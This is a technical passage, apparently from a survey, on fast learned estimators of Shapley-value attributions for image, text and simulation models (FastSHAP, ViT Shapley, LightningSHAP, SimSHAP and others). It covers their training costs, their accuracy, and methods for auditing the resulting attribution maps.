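For images, they left the correction out and reported that the explanations were still good. This is probably because dropping the sum constraint from the regression shifts all the ideal scores for an image by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. In the garbage-truck example, the best scores without the constraint are 5.4, 2.9 and 0.9, each 0.4 too high. Anyone who needs the size of the contributions can apply the correction afterwards, which takes one extra evaluation per image if v(∅) is fixed.

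### The surrogate model

FastSHAP's value function normally comes from a surrogate model, a copy of the classifier that further training has adapted to masked images. If f(x) is the classifier's list of class probabilities for the full image and g(x_S; β) is the surrogate's list for a masked copy, the training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(f(x)\,\Vert\, g(x_S;\beta)\bigr)\Bigr] ,$$

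where the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

Many photographs can produce the same masked copy, and the surrogate gives the same output for all of them. Suppose four photographs look identical in the visible part, and the classifier gives them "garbage truck" probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The single output with the lowest average divergence is their mean, 0.5. A perfectly trained surrogate therefore returns the classifier's average output over all the images that fit the visible part. One surrogate evaluation replaces classifier evaluations on, say, 50 different fillings of the masked part, and it doesn't require a generative model to produce them.

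As with SAGE, this average can assign importance to a feature that the classifier ignores, such as a watermark found mostly on garbage trucks. Someone searching for shortcuts could then wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on the watermark.

FastSHAP also works without a surrogate. Jethani and colleagues compared three value functions on the bank-marketing data: a surrogate, an average over fillings, and a fixed baseline. With all three, the sampling methods needed at least 200 evaluations per explanation to match FastSHAP's accuracy. For shortcut searches, a fixed baseline with the original classifier is the safer choice, as long as the masked copies do not differ too much from the images the classifier was trained on.

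### The training loop

Once the value function is fixed, training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of images and run the explainer on each one to get scores for every player and class.
2. If using the sum correction, apply it to the scores.
3. For each image, draw several random sets of players, pairing each with its complement as Kernel SHAP does.
4. Run the surrogate on the masked copies to get the class probabilities.
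5. For each copy and class, add up the scores of the visible players and compare the sum with the actual change from v(∅). Average the squared differences.
6. Use a backward pass to adjust the explainer's weights. The surrogate's weights stay fixed.

The loop ends when the loss on held-out images stops improving.

A single random mask gives a very noisy estimate of how to change the weights. With b images and m independent masks per image, the variance of the weight adjustment falls in proportion to 1/(mb). Computing the loss for all the classes together reduces the variance further. On tabular data, Jethani and colleagues used 32 to 64 masks per input and found that pairing each mask with its complement improved the explainer's accuracy at every number of masks they tried.

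The image explainer is a ResNet-50 with its final layers replaced by one that outputs a 14 × 14 grid of scores for each class, so one pass explains all the classes. Training started from weights already trained on ImageNet.

### Accuracy on tables and photographs

On tabular data, Jethani and colleagues could check the explainer against Kernel SHAP estimates run until they stopped changing. The table shows how many evaluations per explanation the sampling methods needed to match one pass of FastSHAP on news, census and bankruptcy data.

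| Sampling method | Evaluations to match FastSHAP |
|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 1,200 to 2,000 |
| Kernel SHAP with pairing | 250 to 1,000 |
| Random orders | 300 to 1,000 |
| Random orders, each also run in reverse | 200 to 500 |

Sampling becomes more accurate if it continues past these numbers, whereas FastSHAP's error stays the same until somebody trains a better explainer. The census data has only 12 features, so 4,096 evaluations would give the exact values.

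The image experiments used CIFAR-10, enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels, and Imagenette, a set of 13,394 photographs from ten ImageNet classes. True Shapley values for 196 regions were infeasible to compute, so the researchers measured how accuracy changed on 1,000 images as they hid regions (exclusion) or revealed them (inclusion) in order of importance. A good map has a low exclusion score and a high inclusion score.

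| Method | CIFAR-10 exclusion | CIFAR-10 inclusion | Imagenette exclusion | Imagenette inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Kernel SHAP, zero baseline | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Kernel SHAP, surrogate | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
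| DeepSHAP | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| CXPlain | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

FastSHAP had the best exclusion scores, though Grad-CAM was within the margin of error on Imagenette. Kernel SHAP with the surrogate had the best inclusion scores on both datasets. It estimates the same Shapley values as FastSHAP, so the gaps of up to 0.12 between their scores show that at least one of them has a substantial error.

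The evaluation also suits these two methods because it ran the altered images through a model trained on random masks, much as the surrogate was. The gradient methods and the zero baseline instead explain the original classifier.

FastSHAP needs relatively few training images. With a quarter of the Imagenette training set, about 2,400 images, it still beat most of the other methods on both scores, and with a tenth it remained competitive. However, Imagenette has only ten easily distinguished classes, which makes it a much simpler problem than ImageNet, whose thousand classes include many breeds of dog.

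### Vision transformers

A vision transformer divides a 224 × 224 image into 196 square patches and, in each layer, updates every patch with a weighted mixture of the others. Covert and colleagues hide a patch by setting its weight in these mixtures to zero, so they don't have to choose replacement pixels. The classifier must also be trained on incomplete images. If its original training did not include random masking, they fine-tune a surrogate on randomly masked images, drawing the number of visible patches uniformly.

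ViT Shapley uses FastSHAP's loss and applies the sum correction. Its explainer is itself a vision transformer and starts from an existing trained model, because transformers are hard to train from scratch. ViT Shapley gave the best overall results in a comparison with methods based on attention, gradients and masking, using Imagenette, X-rays of bones and joints, and photographs of pets. It also correctly identified influential patches for classes other than the predicted one.

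Sampling is particularly slow for these models. Covert and colleagues found that Kernel SHAP needed more than 100,000 masked copies of a single image to converge. At 1,000 evaluations a second, that takes at least 100 seconds per image and four years for ImageNet.

### LightningSHAP

FastSHAP must train the surrogate before the explainer. *LightningSHAP* (Napolitano and Cagliero, 2026) combines the two in one network. The network predicts the classifier's output for a masked copy by adding up its own scores for the visible players and converting the totals into probabilities. The loss is lower when the network matches the classifier, keeps its scores consistent with these predictions, and gives the right output when everything is visible. On tabular data, another term compares each score with the effect of showing that feature alone.

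This reduced training time by 30% on CIFAR-10 and 54% on Imagenette. The exclusion and inclusion scores were 0.419 and 0.798 on CIFAR-10, and 0.499 and 0.784 on Imagenette. These are within about 0.02 of FastSHAP's published results, which is too small a difference to matter when the experiments used separately trained classifiers.

LightningSHAP had a lower error than FastSHAP on each of ten tabular datasets. On the census data, for example, its error was 0.048, compared with 0.087 for FastSHAP. Sampling random orders was much slower but had an error of only 0.004.

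LightningSHAP's combined network does not have FastSHAP's theoretical guarantee, so the only evidence for its accuracy is experimental. A separate surrogate can learn interactions between regions, such as a watermark mattering less once the truck is visible. LightningSHAP gives each region one score per class and predicts the output for every masked copy from sums of those scores, so it can represent only the interactions that arise when the sums are converted to probabilities.

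### Explaining simulations on different grids

FastSHAP's explainer has a fixed number of outputs, so scoring a finer grid requires training a new explainer. *OperatorSHAP* removes this restriction for models that predict physical processes, such as the spread of heat or the flow of water. Its explainer outputs the attribution per unit of length or area, and adding up this density over a cell gives the cell's score. Training uses FastSHAP's loss on grids of several sizes.

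The table shows how closely the scores correlated with a reference computed with 300,000 evaluations. The first equation describes one-dimensional flow and the second describes two-dimensional shallow water. Regression MSR and Kernel SHAP used 1,024 evaluations for 64 and 256 cells, and 2,048 for 1,024 cells.

| Equation | Cells | OperatorSHAP | Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | Regression MSR | Kernel SHAP |
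|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 64 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.979 | 0.999 |
| Burgers | 256 | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.596 | 0.946 |
| Burgers | 1,024 | 0.900 | 0.958 | 0.240 | 0.050 |
| Shallow water | 64 | 0.996 | 0.729 | 0.949 | 0.970 |
| Shallow water | 256 | 0.964 | 0.915 | 0.850 | 0.927 |
| Shallow water | 1,024 | 0.923 | 0.898 | 0.910 | 0.136 |

OperatorSHAP's accuracy falls as the grid gets finer, but much more slowly than Kernel SHAP's at these budgets. Integrated Gradients matches or outperforms OperatorSHAP on most of the equations because the effects of different cells are nearly additive. When the researchers replaced the output with a yes-or-no threshold, Integrated Gradients returned only zeros, while OperatorSHAP's correlation on the Burgers equation was still 0.975 with 256 cells. A trained explainer may therefore be most useful when the output's derivatives are uninformative.

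An explainer used on several grids may still need to be trained on the finest one. In a two-dimensional heat-flow test, leaving the 1,024-cell grid out of training reduced the correlation on that grid from 0.929 to 0.793. Training took so many evaluations that OperatorSHAP saved computation only after 11,000 to 370,000 explanations, depending on the equation and the method it was compared with.

### When FastSHAP's loss is not enough

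*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains classifiers of time series, mainly electrocardiograms. It attributes each prediction to features of named stretches of the signal, such as the sharp spike of a heartbeat. To hide a stretch, GRAIL generates a plausible replacement. It computes Owen values by sampling, which takes several seconds per signal.

The researchers trained two fast explainers to replace the sampling. One uses FastSHAP's loss and is roughly 1,000 times faster. The other learns from Owen values already computed for 400 to 1,000 signals. They measured faithfulness as the rank correlation between each stretch's score and the actual effect of replacing that stretch.

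| Data | Sampled Owen values | Explainer with FastSHAP's loss | Explainer trained on Owen values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiograms, two databases | 0.828 | 0.556 | 0.776 |
| Electrocardiograms with age and sex | 0.657 | 0.381 | 0.533 |

On two synthetic datasets, the explainer trained with FastSHAP's loss scored near or below zero on faithfulness. Menadjiev and colleagues suspected that this was because the masked parts of signals were filled with pieces of other signals in training but with generated replacements in the test. They retrained it with generated replacements, but its faithfulness hardly changed.

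The two explainers differ in design as well as training, so the comparison does not prove that training on computed values works better than training with FastSHAP's loss. One of the second explainer's inputs records how the classifier's output changes when parts of the signal are hidden. Computing that input takes extra classifier evaluations, so a complete explanation takes more than one pass and is three to five times slower than with the first explainer. The results still show that low error on FastSHAP's original benchmarks does not guarantee a faithful explainer for other data.

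### Full pixel resolution

None of these methods has been shown to give accurate Shapley values for all 150,528 features of a photograph. The image experiments in *FastSHAP* and *ViT Shapley* score 196 regions, and those in *OperatorSHAP* use at most 1,024 cells. *LightningSHAP* mentions pixel-wise estimates for images in a footnote, but it compares only rankings and does not check the scores against Shapley values.

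Training the network to sufficient accuracy is harder than producing a large enough output, since segmentation networks already label every pixel in one pass. If the scores add up to 1 and the typical error should be no larger than the average score, the relation between loss and error limits the excess loss to about 0.0004 for 196 regions. For 150,528 features, the limit is about 0.0000003, roughly 1,600 times smaller. The requirement is less severe if a few features hold most of the attribution, but the explainer then has to find them.

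Checking the result would also take a lot of computation. The reference for OperatorSHAP's finest grid used about 293 evaluations per cell. At that rate, a reference for every feature of one photograph would need 44 million evaluations, or about 12 hours at 1,000 evaluations a second. A test set of 100 photographs would take 51 days.

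## Training on cheap estimates, and when training pays

FastSHAP trains an explainer without precomputed attributions, by comparing sums of the explainer's scores with the model's outputs for masked copies of the images. CXPlain and the more faithful of GRAIL's two explainers use ordinary regression, which is the more familiar way to train a network. An existing method computes attributions for a set of training images, and the network learns to match these labels. The computation required depends on how accurate the labels have to be.

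### Accurate labels

In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) used labels that were as accurate as their computing resources allowed. They explained two classifiers built on the language model BERT. One classifies Yelp reviews as positive or negative, and the other classifies the logical relation between two sentences. The players are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each label was an average over 25 random orders, which took about 184 seconds per review on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor. The explainer was another BERT network with a final layer that scores each token, trained to minimise the squared difference between its scores and the labels.

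The trained explainer scores a text in under 50 milliseconds. The table shows how well the rankings from several methods correlated with those from 25 random orders.

| Method | Yelp reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained explainer | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Two random orders | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Three random orders | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Kernel SHAP, 200 masked copies | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Kernel SHAP, 2,000 masked copies | 0.51 | 0.60 |
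| Another 25 random orders | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The explainer is about as accurate as three random orders on reviews and two on sentence pairs. Its scores can also be a starting point for sampling. Adding two random orders to them raised the correlation on reviews to 0.64, compared with 0.52 for two orders alone. With five orders, starting from the explainer's scores made little difference (0.71 compared with 0.69).

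About 5,000 labelled reviews were enough for good performance, but computing their labels takes almost 11 days at 184 seconds per review. With the same amount of computation, Yang and colleagues could have labelled 125,000 reviews using one random order for each. Those labels would have been far noisier, but the added noise matters less than one might expect.

### Why unbiased noise does no lasting harm

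Suppose the explainer gives a player the score g, and the true score is φ. The label is a random estimate that is too high by b on average and has variance τ². The expected squared difference between the score and the label is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(g - \tilde\phi)^2\bigr] = (g - \phi - b)^2 + \tau^2 .$$

The cross term vanishes because the noise averages to zero. Training can't change τ², so the loss is lowest when g equals φ + b. This output differs from the true score φ by exactly the labels' bias b, so if the labels are unbiased, the best output is the true score, however large their variance.

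In the garbage-truck example, a single random order gives the watermark a score of 1 or 4 with equal probability. If the model predicts g, its expected squared error is (g − 2.5)² + 2.25, which is smallest when g is the Shapley value of 2.5, even though no training label equals 2.5.

The network usually gets only one label per image, so it has to average across images. If 100 photographs of garbage trucks have nearly the same attribution, a network that treats them alike outputs the average of their 100 labels. Its typical error is then 0.15, which would take 100 random orders to reach on a single photograph. But the network may also average over real differences. If only one of the 100 photographs has a watermark, its label has little influence on the result.

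*Stochastic Amortization*, by Covert, Kim and colleagues, extends the calculation to explainers that have not reached the minimum. Write L̃ for the loss on the noisy labels, N for their average variance, B for their average squared bias and L for the explainer's true mean squared error. Then

$$\Bigl(\sqrt{\tilde L - N} - \sqrt{B}\Bigr)^2 \;\le\; L \;\le\; \Bigl(\sqrt{\tilde L - N} + \sqrt{B}\Bigr)^2 .$$

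Without bias, the true error L equals the loss minus the noise, L̃ − N. If the loss is 0.04 above the noise and the squared bias is 0.09, the true error could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.25. If further training brings the loss down to the noise level, the true error will be 0.09.

#### What variance costs

Noisy labels slow training. For a linear explainer, the paper proves that the expected excess loss after T steps is at most proportional to (N + c)/T. The constant c does not depend on the noise, and N here gives more weight to inputs with large values. Averaging r random orders per label divides the variance by r, but each label then takes r times as long to compute.

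If every step uses a new image, the labelling needed for a given guarantee is proportional to r(N/r + c), or N + cr, which is smallest when r is 1. This matches the earlier result for dataset averages, where one run on each of many images was best. But training steps also take computing time, and the supply of images is limited, so somewhat better labels may be worthwhile in practice. The paper leaves the best balance open.

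With a small dataset, a flexible network can also memorise the noise in each label. The usual protection is to stop training when the loss on separate validation images stops falling. In the paper's image experiments, the validation labels are independent estimates as noisy as the training labels. They can still be used to decide when to stop, because the noise adds the same constant to every candidate network's expected loss.

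### The Imagenette experiment

Covert, Kim and colleagues tested the idea on the 9,469 training images of Imagenette, each divided into 196 regions. The networks followed the design of ViT Shapley, with an explainer slightly larger than the classifier. They used Kernel SHAP to compute one label for each training image. Kernel SHAP's bias is small and shrinks as the sample grows. To measure accuracy, they ran Kernel SHAP on 100 images with a million masked copies of each. At 1,000 evaluations a second, this would take 28 hours.

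Trained on labels computed from only 512 masked copies each, the explainer had about the same squared error as Kernel SHAP with 20,000 copies, about 40 times as many. Across the label qualities tested, its predictions were as accurate as estimates from 10,000 to 40,000 copies. The network was therefore much more accurate than its training labels. Labels from random orders gave similar results.

Training took little computation compared with labelling. One pass of the explainer takes about 21.3 billion operations and one pass of the classifier 17.6 billion. If a training step counts as three forward passes, each run through the training set takes as much computation as classifying 3.65 more masked copies of each image, and fifty runs take as much as classifying 183.

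Both methods were given the same amount of computation per image. Kernel SHAP alone used its default of 2,440 masked copies, while the explainer used 2,257 copies for its labels and computation equivalent to the other 183 for training. The explainer had lower error at every dataset size from 250 images to about 10,000, and its advantage grew with the dataset. The researchers did not repeat the runs to measure random variation, but chance is unlikely to explain a fortyfold saving.

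For anyone who has already run Kernel SHAP on a whole dataset, training a network on the estimates adds about 7% to the computation and, based on these results, should make them more accurate. The network was also more accurate than Kernel SHAP on new images at most dataset sizes, so it may be enough to run Kernel SHAP on part of a dataset and use the network to predict the rest.

Regression and FastSHAP had similar errors when compared on the same data with the same total computation, though FastSHAP was slightly more accurate at the largest budget. Regression is simpler to program and works with any unbiased estimator.

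### Labels that don't work

The most accurate labels are not always the best for training. SGD-Shapley solves Kernel SHAP's regression through many small corrections, and its estimates are biased. In the Imagenette experiment, it often had the lowest squared error of the three estimators, but the explainer trained on its labels was the only one that failed.

An estimate's squared error is its variance plus its squared bias, and averaging across images reduces only the variance. Suppose one estimator has a variance of 1 and no bias, while another has a variance of 0.2 and a squared bias of 0.3. The second has half the squared error on a single image. After averaging over 100 similar images, the first has a squared error of 0.01 and the second 0.302.

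Bias explains only part of the failure. A network that had learned the average of the SGD-Shapley labels perfectly would have had their bias but not their variance, so its squared error would have been lower than theirs. The explainer's predictions were worse than the labels, so it must also have learned that average poorly.

LIME scores and Banzhaf values are small for most images and very large for a few. Squared error depends mainly on the large ones, so a network can keep it low by fitting those and predicting almost zero for everything else. Training lowered the squared error, but the network's rankings of regions were worse than those in the noisy labels.

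Rescaling each label to the same length modestly improved the rankings, at least when the labels were noisy. It also introduced some bias, because the scaling factor comes from the noisy label. Shapley values vary less in size than LIME and Banzhaf values, partly because their total is fixed. LIME and Banzhaf values mostly measure what happens when about half the image is hidden, and many predictions barely change at that point.

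### New estimates at every step

Labels can be computed during training. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2023) presents SimSHAP, which draws a few new masked copies of an image each time it appears in training. SimSHAP turns these copies into a rough label with the running-average estimator and uses the label once.

A single label can be far from the Shapley values. In the garbage-truck example, suppose the only masked copy drawn shows the truck alone, with a logit of 8. The estimator gives 18.7 for the truck and −5.3 each for the watermark and the street, while their Shapley values are 5, 2.5 and 0.5 respectively. Averaging the labels from all six masked copies between the empty and the full image gives exactly the Shapley values, so the expected loss is still lowest there.

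For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues scored 256 regions per image and used eight masked copies per label. Over 500 passes through the training set, each image therefore contributed 4,000 masked copies. SimSHAP was about as accurate as FastSHAP on tabular data and trained faster, taking 7.5 minutes instead of 11.1 on the census data. On CIFAR-10 it trained more slowly, taking 324 minutes compared with 98 for FastSHAP.

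This may be because SimSHAP's labels stay equally noisy throughout training. FastSHAP's loss depends on the gap between predicted and actual outputs, so as the explainer improves, both the gap and the noise in the corrections shrink.

Zhang and colleagues also used Iris, a small table of flower measurements, to measure the effect of too little training data. The average distance from the reference scores was 0.577 after training on five flowers and 0.033 after training on 120. They attribute the larger distance to the network learning the noise in the labels, though five flowers would be too few to generalize from even if the labels were exact.

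### The break-even number

Training an explainer saves time only if there are enough images to explain. If training takes C minutes, and an explanation takes t₁ minutes with the old method and t₂ with the explainer, the number of images at which the total times are equal is

$$n^* = \frac{C}{t_1 - t_2} .$$

Jethani and colleagues timed FastSHAP on Imagenette using one Nvidia V100 GPU. Training took 146.49 minutes, and explaining 1,000 images then took 0.04 minutes. The last column applies each method's speed to the ImageNet training set.

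| Method | Minutes per 1,000 images | Images to break even | All of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 1,089.5 | 134 | 970 days |
| DeepSHAP | 6.01 | 24,500 | 5.3 days |
| SmoothGrad | 1.05 | 145,000 | 22 hours |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.92 | 166,000 | 20 hours |
| Grad-CAM | 0.30 | 560,000 | 6.4 hours |
| FastSHAP, after training | 0.04 | – | 51 minutes |

Training FastSHAP saves time over Kernel SHAP almost immediately, but it saves time over Grad-CAM only after more than half a million images. Derivative methods such as Grad-CAM don't estimate Shapley values, so the main reason to choose FastSHAP over them is to get those estimates.

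The break-even number depends heavily on how fast Kernel SHAP runs. It took 65 seconds per image, which is only 37 evaluations a second if it used the default 2,440 masked copies. At 1,000 evaluations a second, each image would take 2.44 seconds, and the break-even number would rise from 134 to about 3,600 images, assuming the training time stayed the same. Training would then take longer than running Kernel SHAP for someone who needs accurate maps of only 3,000 images.

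Integrated Gradients took only about three times as long as Grad-CAM, so it probably used few steps. If it took 0.32 seconds per image, as reported earlier for 200 steps on another network, FastSHAP would make up its training time after about 28,000 images.

#### What the training time covers

Jethani and colleagues do not break down the 146 minutes, but they list 73 minutes for training the surrogate model alone, so the explainer probably accounts for the other half. If the surrogate's 73 minutes came on top of the 146, the break-even numbers would rise by half, to 202 images for Kernel SHAP, 250,000 for Integrated Gradients and 845,000 for Grad-CAM. Someone who would train a surrogate for Kernel SHAP anyway has to recover only the explainer's share of the training time. Kernel SHAP takes 586 minutes per 1,000 images with the surrogate, so they would break even after about 125 images.

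Finding settings that work can take longer than the final training run. Yang and colleagues searched extensively for settings that would let FastSHAP explain their text classifiers. The final run still took three days on an A100, and its rank correlations were only 0.18 and 0.23.

They blame using only 32 masked copies per text, the most that would fit in memory. However, *Stochastic Amortization* reports good results from FastSHAP with 32 copies per image at each step. The batch size of one text is a more likely cause, because it made each network update very noisy.

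C should also include the time spent computing labels in advance. The 5,000 labels for Yelp reviews took 10.6 days. Kernel SHAP with 2,000 masked copies takes 33.4 seconds per review, so the explainer saves time after about 27,500 reviews. Compared with the 200-copy version, which is much less accurate but takes only 3.47 seconds per review, the explainer saves time after nearly 270,000 reviews.

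#### The number of classes

If each image needs attributions for all ten Imagenette classes and Integrated Gradients therefore takes ten times as long, FastSHAP takes less total time, including training, after 16,000 images instead of 166,000. The corresponding numbers for Kernel SHAP and Grad-CAM hardly change, since neither has to start again for each class.

### Training an explainer for ImageNet

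The 146 minutes were for Imagenette, which has 9,469 training images and ten classes. On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, FastSHAP took 694 minutes. That is 4.7 times as long for 5.3 times as many images, so training time seems to grow roughly in proportion to the number of images. At the Imagenette rate, training on all 1,281,167 ImageNet images would take about 14 days on the same processor.

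Training FastSHAP would take 14 days, compared with 970 days to run Kernel SHAP and 20 hours to run Integrated Gradients. If each image needed an explanation for only one class, FastSHAP would be slower overall than Integrated Gradients, even if it explained every image. If all 1,000 classes were needed, Integrated Gradients would take more than two years and FastSHAP would be faster, but its accuracy with so many classes is unknown.

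Training on part of the dataset can reduce the time. On the assumed hardware, labelling 100,000 images with 512 masked copies each takes 14 hours. Fifty training passes through those images take the equivalent of another five hours of evaluations, and predicting attributions for the whole dataset takes 26 minutes. The total is under 20 hours, compared with 36 days to evaluate 2,440 masked copies of every image in the dataset.

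Those predictions might not be as good as the ones for Imagenette, because ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes. A set of 100,000 images would include only about 100 per class, compared with more than 900 in the Imagenette experiment. *Stochastic Amortization* lists datasets of millions of images as future work and warns that it is hard to know in advance how much labelling a given accuracy requires.

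### When the classifier changes

An explainer predicts the attributions of one particular classifier. If developers retrain the classifier, the old explainer still produces plausible maps, but they describe a model that is no longer in use. To train a new explainer, developers have to compute new labels or, for FastSHAP, run new masked copies, and they also have to retrain any surrogate. Starting from the old explainer's weights may shorten the training, but the new classifier still has to process the masked copies. Developers also need a new explainer if they change the baseline.

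Therefore, n* should be compared with the number of images explained between classifier updates. A team that replaces its classifier monthly and explains 10,000 images a month would save time by using FastSHAP instead of Kernel SHAP, even at 1,000 evaluations a second. But FastSHAP would take longer than Integrated Gradients as timed on Imagenette.

New data can be less of a problem for a trained explainer than a new model. Yang and colleagues applied their Yelp classifier and its explainer to film reviews without retraining either. The explainer's rankings correlated at about 0.50 with those from 25 random orders, slightly better than the 0.46 for Kernel SHAP with 100 masked copies. Yang and colleagues still advise checking such explanations before relying on them.

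OperatorSHAP, which also has a high break-even number, remarks that few users will want so many explanations of an unchanged model. Explaining a large image dataset is one exception, because the classifier is fixed and the number of images is known, often more than a million.

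## Checking that fast attributions are right

A fast method's heatmap looks plausible whether or not its scores are correct. Checking them means testing separately whether they are close to the quantity the method approximates, such as the Shapley values for a particular baseline, and whether that quantity describes the classifier usefully. For example, exact Shapley values for a black cat, computed with a black baseline, would pass the first check but hide how much the classifier depends on the cat.

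### Auditing a random sample

An audit answers the first question by comparing fast scores with slow, accurate ones on a few images:

1. Draw 100 images at random from the dataset, and keep them out of the explainer's training.
2. Run a sampling estimator on each image until its scores nearly stop changing. Use the same class, regions, baseline and value function as the fast method, because otherwise the audit compares two different quantities.
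3. Report the average squared error, the rank correlation and the worst cases.

With 196 regions and a million masked copies per image, as in the Imagenette experiment, step 2 takes 28 hours. That adds about 3% to a 36-day run of Kernel SHAP on ImageNet, but it is longer than training an explainer on 100,000 labelled images takes. The typical random error with a million copies is about a twentieth of the error with 2,440. In the same 28 hours, an auditor could run 100,000 copies on each of 1,000 images, which gives a noisier reference but many more chances to find a bad map. Auditing Integrated Gradients is much quicker because the reference is the same formula with more steps. With 2,000 steps, 100 images take ten minutes.

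To judge whether the explainer's average error is low, the auditor can compare it with the error from giving every image the same average map. If the explainer's error is barely lower, it has learned little about individual images. For the worst cases, the auditor can report the error that 5% of the images exceed and look at the ten worst maps next to their references. A sample of 100 images has a 95% chance of including a failure that affects 3% of images, but only a 10% chance of including one that affects 0.1%.

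Noise in the reference makes the explainer look worse than it is. Splitting the masked copies into two independent runs corrects for this when estimating the average squared error. If the explainer gives a score g and the two runs give r₁ and r₂, the product (g − r₁)(g − r₂) equals the true squared error on average, provided each run is unbiased. Suppose an explainer gives the watermark in the garbage-truck example a score of 3. The true score is 2.5, so the squared error is 0.25. A single random order gives 1 or 4, and the four equally likely pairs of orders give products of 4, −2, −2 and 1, which average to 0.25. The products are too noisy to judge single images, so finding the worst cases still requires an accurate reference.

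### Changing the random seed

A faster test is to run an estimator twice with different random seeds and see whether the results agree. Two runs of 2,440 masked copies on 100 images take eight minutes.

Yang and colleagues did this for their text classifiers, using five seeds on 500 reviews and 500 sentence pairs. The table shows how well the word rankings for a review agreed between seeds.

| Method | Rank correlation between seeds | Top five words in common | Seconds per review |
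|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, 25 masked copies | 0.04 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Kernel SHAP, 200 masked copies | 0.16 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Kernel SHAP, 2,000 masked copies | 0.37 | 2.5 | 33 |
| Kernel SHAP, 8,000 masked copies | 0.63 | 3.7 | 123 |
| 25 random orders | 0.84 | 3.4 | 184 |

With 200 copies, two runs of Kernel SHAP shared on average only one of their five top-ranked words. Yang and colleagues conclude that the method needs more than 2,000 copies to become stable. They give its running time as about 183 seconds per review in their introduction, but in their results that is the time for 25 random orders. Attributions for longer texts were less stable, and agreement between runs had already dropped noticeably at 20 tokens. An image with 196 regions has far more features to score than a 20-token text, so its attributions should be tested for stability too.

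Two noisy runs correlate less with each other than each does with the true scores. If their errors are independent and equally large, each run's correlation with the true scores is roughly the square root of the correlation between the runs. A correlation of 0.37 between runs with different seeds would then mean that each correlates at about 0.6 with the true scores.

The experiment also shows why an audit should report more than squared error. The runs with 25 copies had the smallest average squared difference in the test, which rounds to zero, but their rankings were almost unrelated. Probably 25 copies are too few to determine the scores, so most scores stay near zero in every run.

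A seed test detects random error but not bias. An explainer network passes it because it always returns the same scores for the same image, however wrong they are. The equivalent test for an explainer is to train a second one with a different seed and compare the two networks' maps.

### Proven bounds

Sampling provides a reference that is probably accurate. VeriSHAP, the algorithm by Boetius and colleagues that handles masked copies in groups, provides limits that the true score cannot lie outside. For player i, each group B fixes s of the other players, r of them visible, and leaves the rest free. If adding i changes the output by at least l_B and at most u_B anywhere in the group, then

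$$\sum_B \Lambda_B\, l_B \;\le\; \phi_i \;\le\; \sum_B \Lambda_B\, u_B , \qquad \Lambda_B = \frac{1}{(s+1)\binom{s}{r}} .$$

In the garbage-truck example, the watermark adds between 1 and 4, so with a single group its score must lie between 1 and 4. Splitting on the truck gives two groups, each with weight 1/2. The watermark always adds 4 when the truck is hidden and 1 when it is visible. The lower and upper limits on its score are now both 2.5, so there is no need to split on the street.

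The networks in these tests are small. The digit classifier with 64 regions has two convolutional layers, with 4 and 8 channels, followed by fully connected layers of 392, 64 and 10 units. By comparison, ResNet-50 has about 50 layers with up to 2,048 channels. The networks for tabular data mostly have one to three hidden layers of 4 to 64 units. Boetius and colleagues also computed bounds for networks with up to 64 channels that classify CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs, allowing two hours per image.

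Running time depends on more than the size of the network. On a dataset of mushrooms with 22 features, the researchers widened a single hidden layer from one unit to 32,768, and the time grew only in proportion to the number of weights. They suggest that the networks learned similar decision boundaries, so most of them needed a similar number of splits. The width of the first bounds predicted well how many splits a network would need, so a user can decide early whether to continue.

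For ImageNet classifiers, VeriSHAP is more useful for testing estimators than for auditing maps. Using its exact values for small networks, Boetius and colleagues confirmed that Leverage SHAP was more accurate than Kernel SHAP. Regression MSR with trees had done very well on tree-based models but was erratic on neural networks, which is a reason to audit it on the actual classifier before using it on a large dataset.

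### Inclusion and exclusion curves

The second question is whether the scores describe the classifier usefully, and there are no reference values for this. The usual tests, which the FastSHAP experiments used, are exclusion and inclusion. Exclusion removes regions of the image in order of importance, most important first, and inclusion adds them in the same order. Each test plots the classifier's output or accuracy as the regions change and measures the area under the curve. A good ranking has a small area for exclusion and a large area for inclusion.

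The garbage-truck example shows why both curves are useful. The areas below are averages over the three steps, with straight lines between the points.

| Order | Exclusion area | Inclusion area |
|---|---|---|
| Truck, watermark, street | 4.67 | 7.67 |
| Truck, street, watermark | 6.00 | 7.67 |
| Street, watermark, truck | 7.67 | 4.67 |

Once the truck is visible, adding either the watermark or the street raises the logit from 8 to 9, so the inclusion curve is the same whichever comes second. The exclusion curve distinguishes the two orders, because the watermark alone keeps the logit at 6 after the truck and the street are removed.

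The names of these scores, and whether a higher score is better, vary between papers. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) removes the least relevant pixels first and calls the area under the resulting curve a deletion score, so a higher score is better. That curve is an inclusion curve read backwards. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) hides 196 patches one by one, once from most to least relevant and once in reverse, and subtracts one area from the other. Running both orders takes 392 evaluations per image, which adds up to less than seven minutes for 1,000 images.

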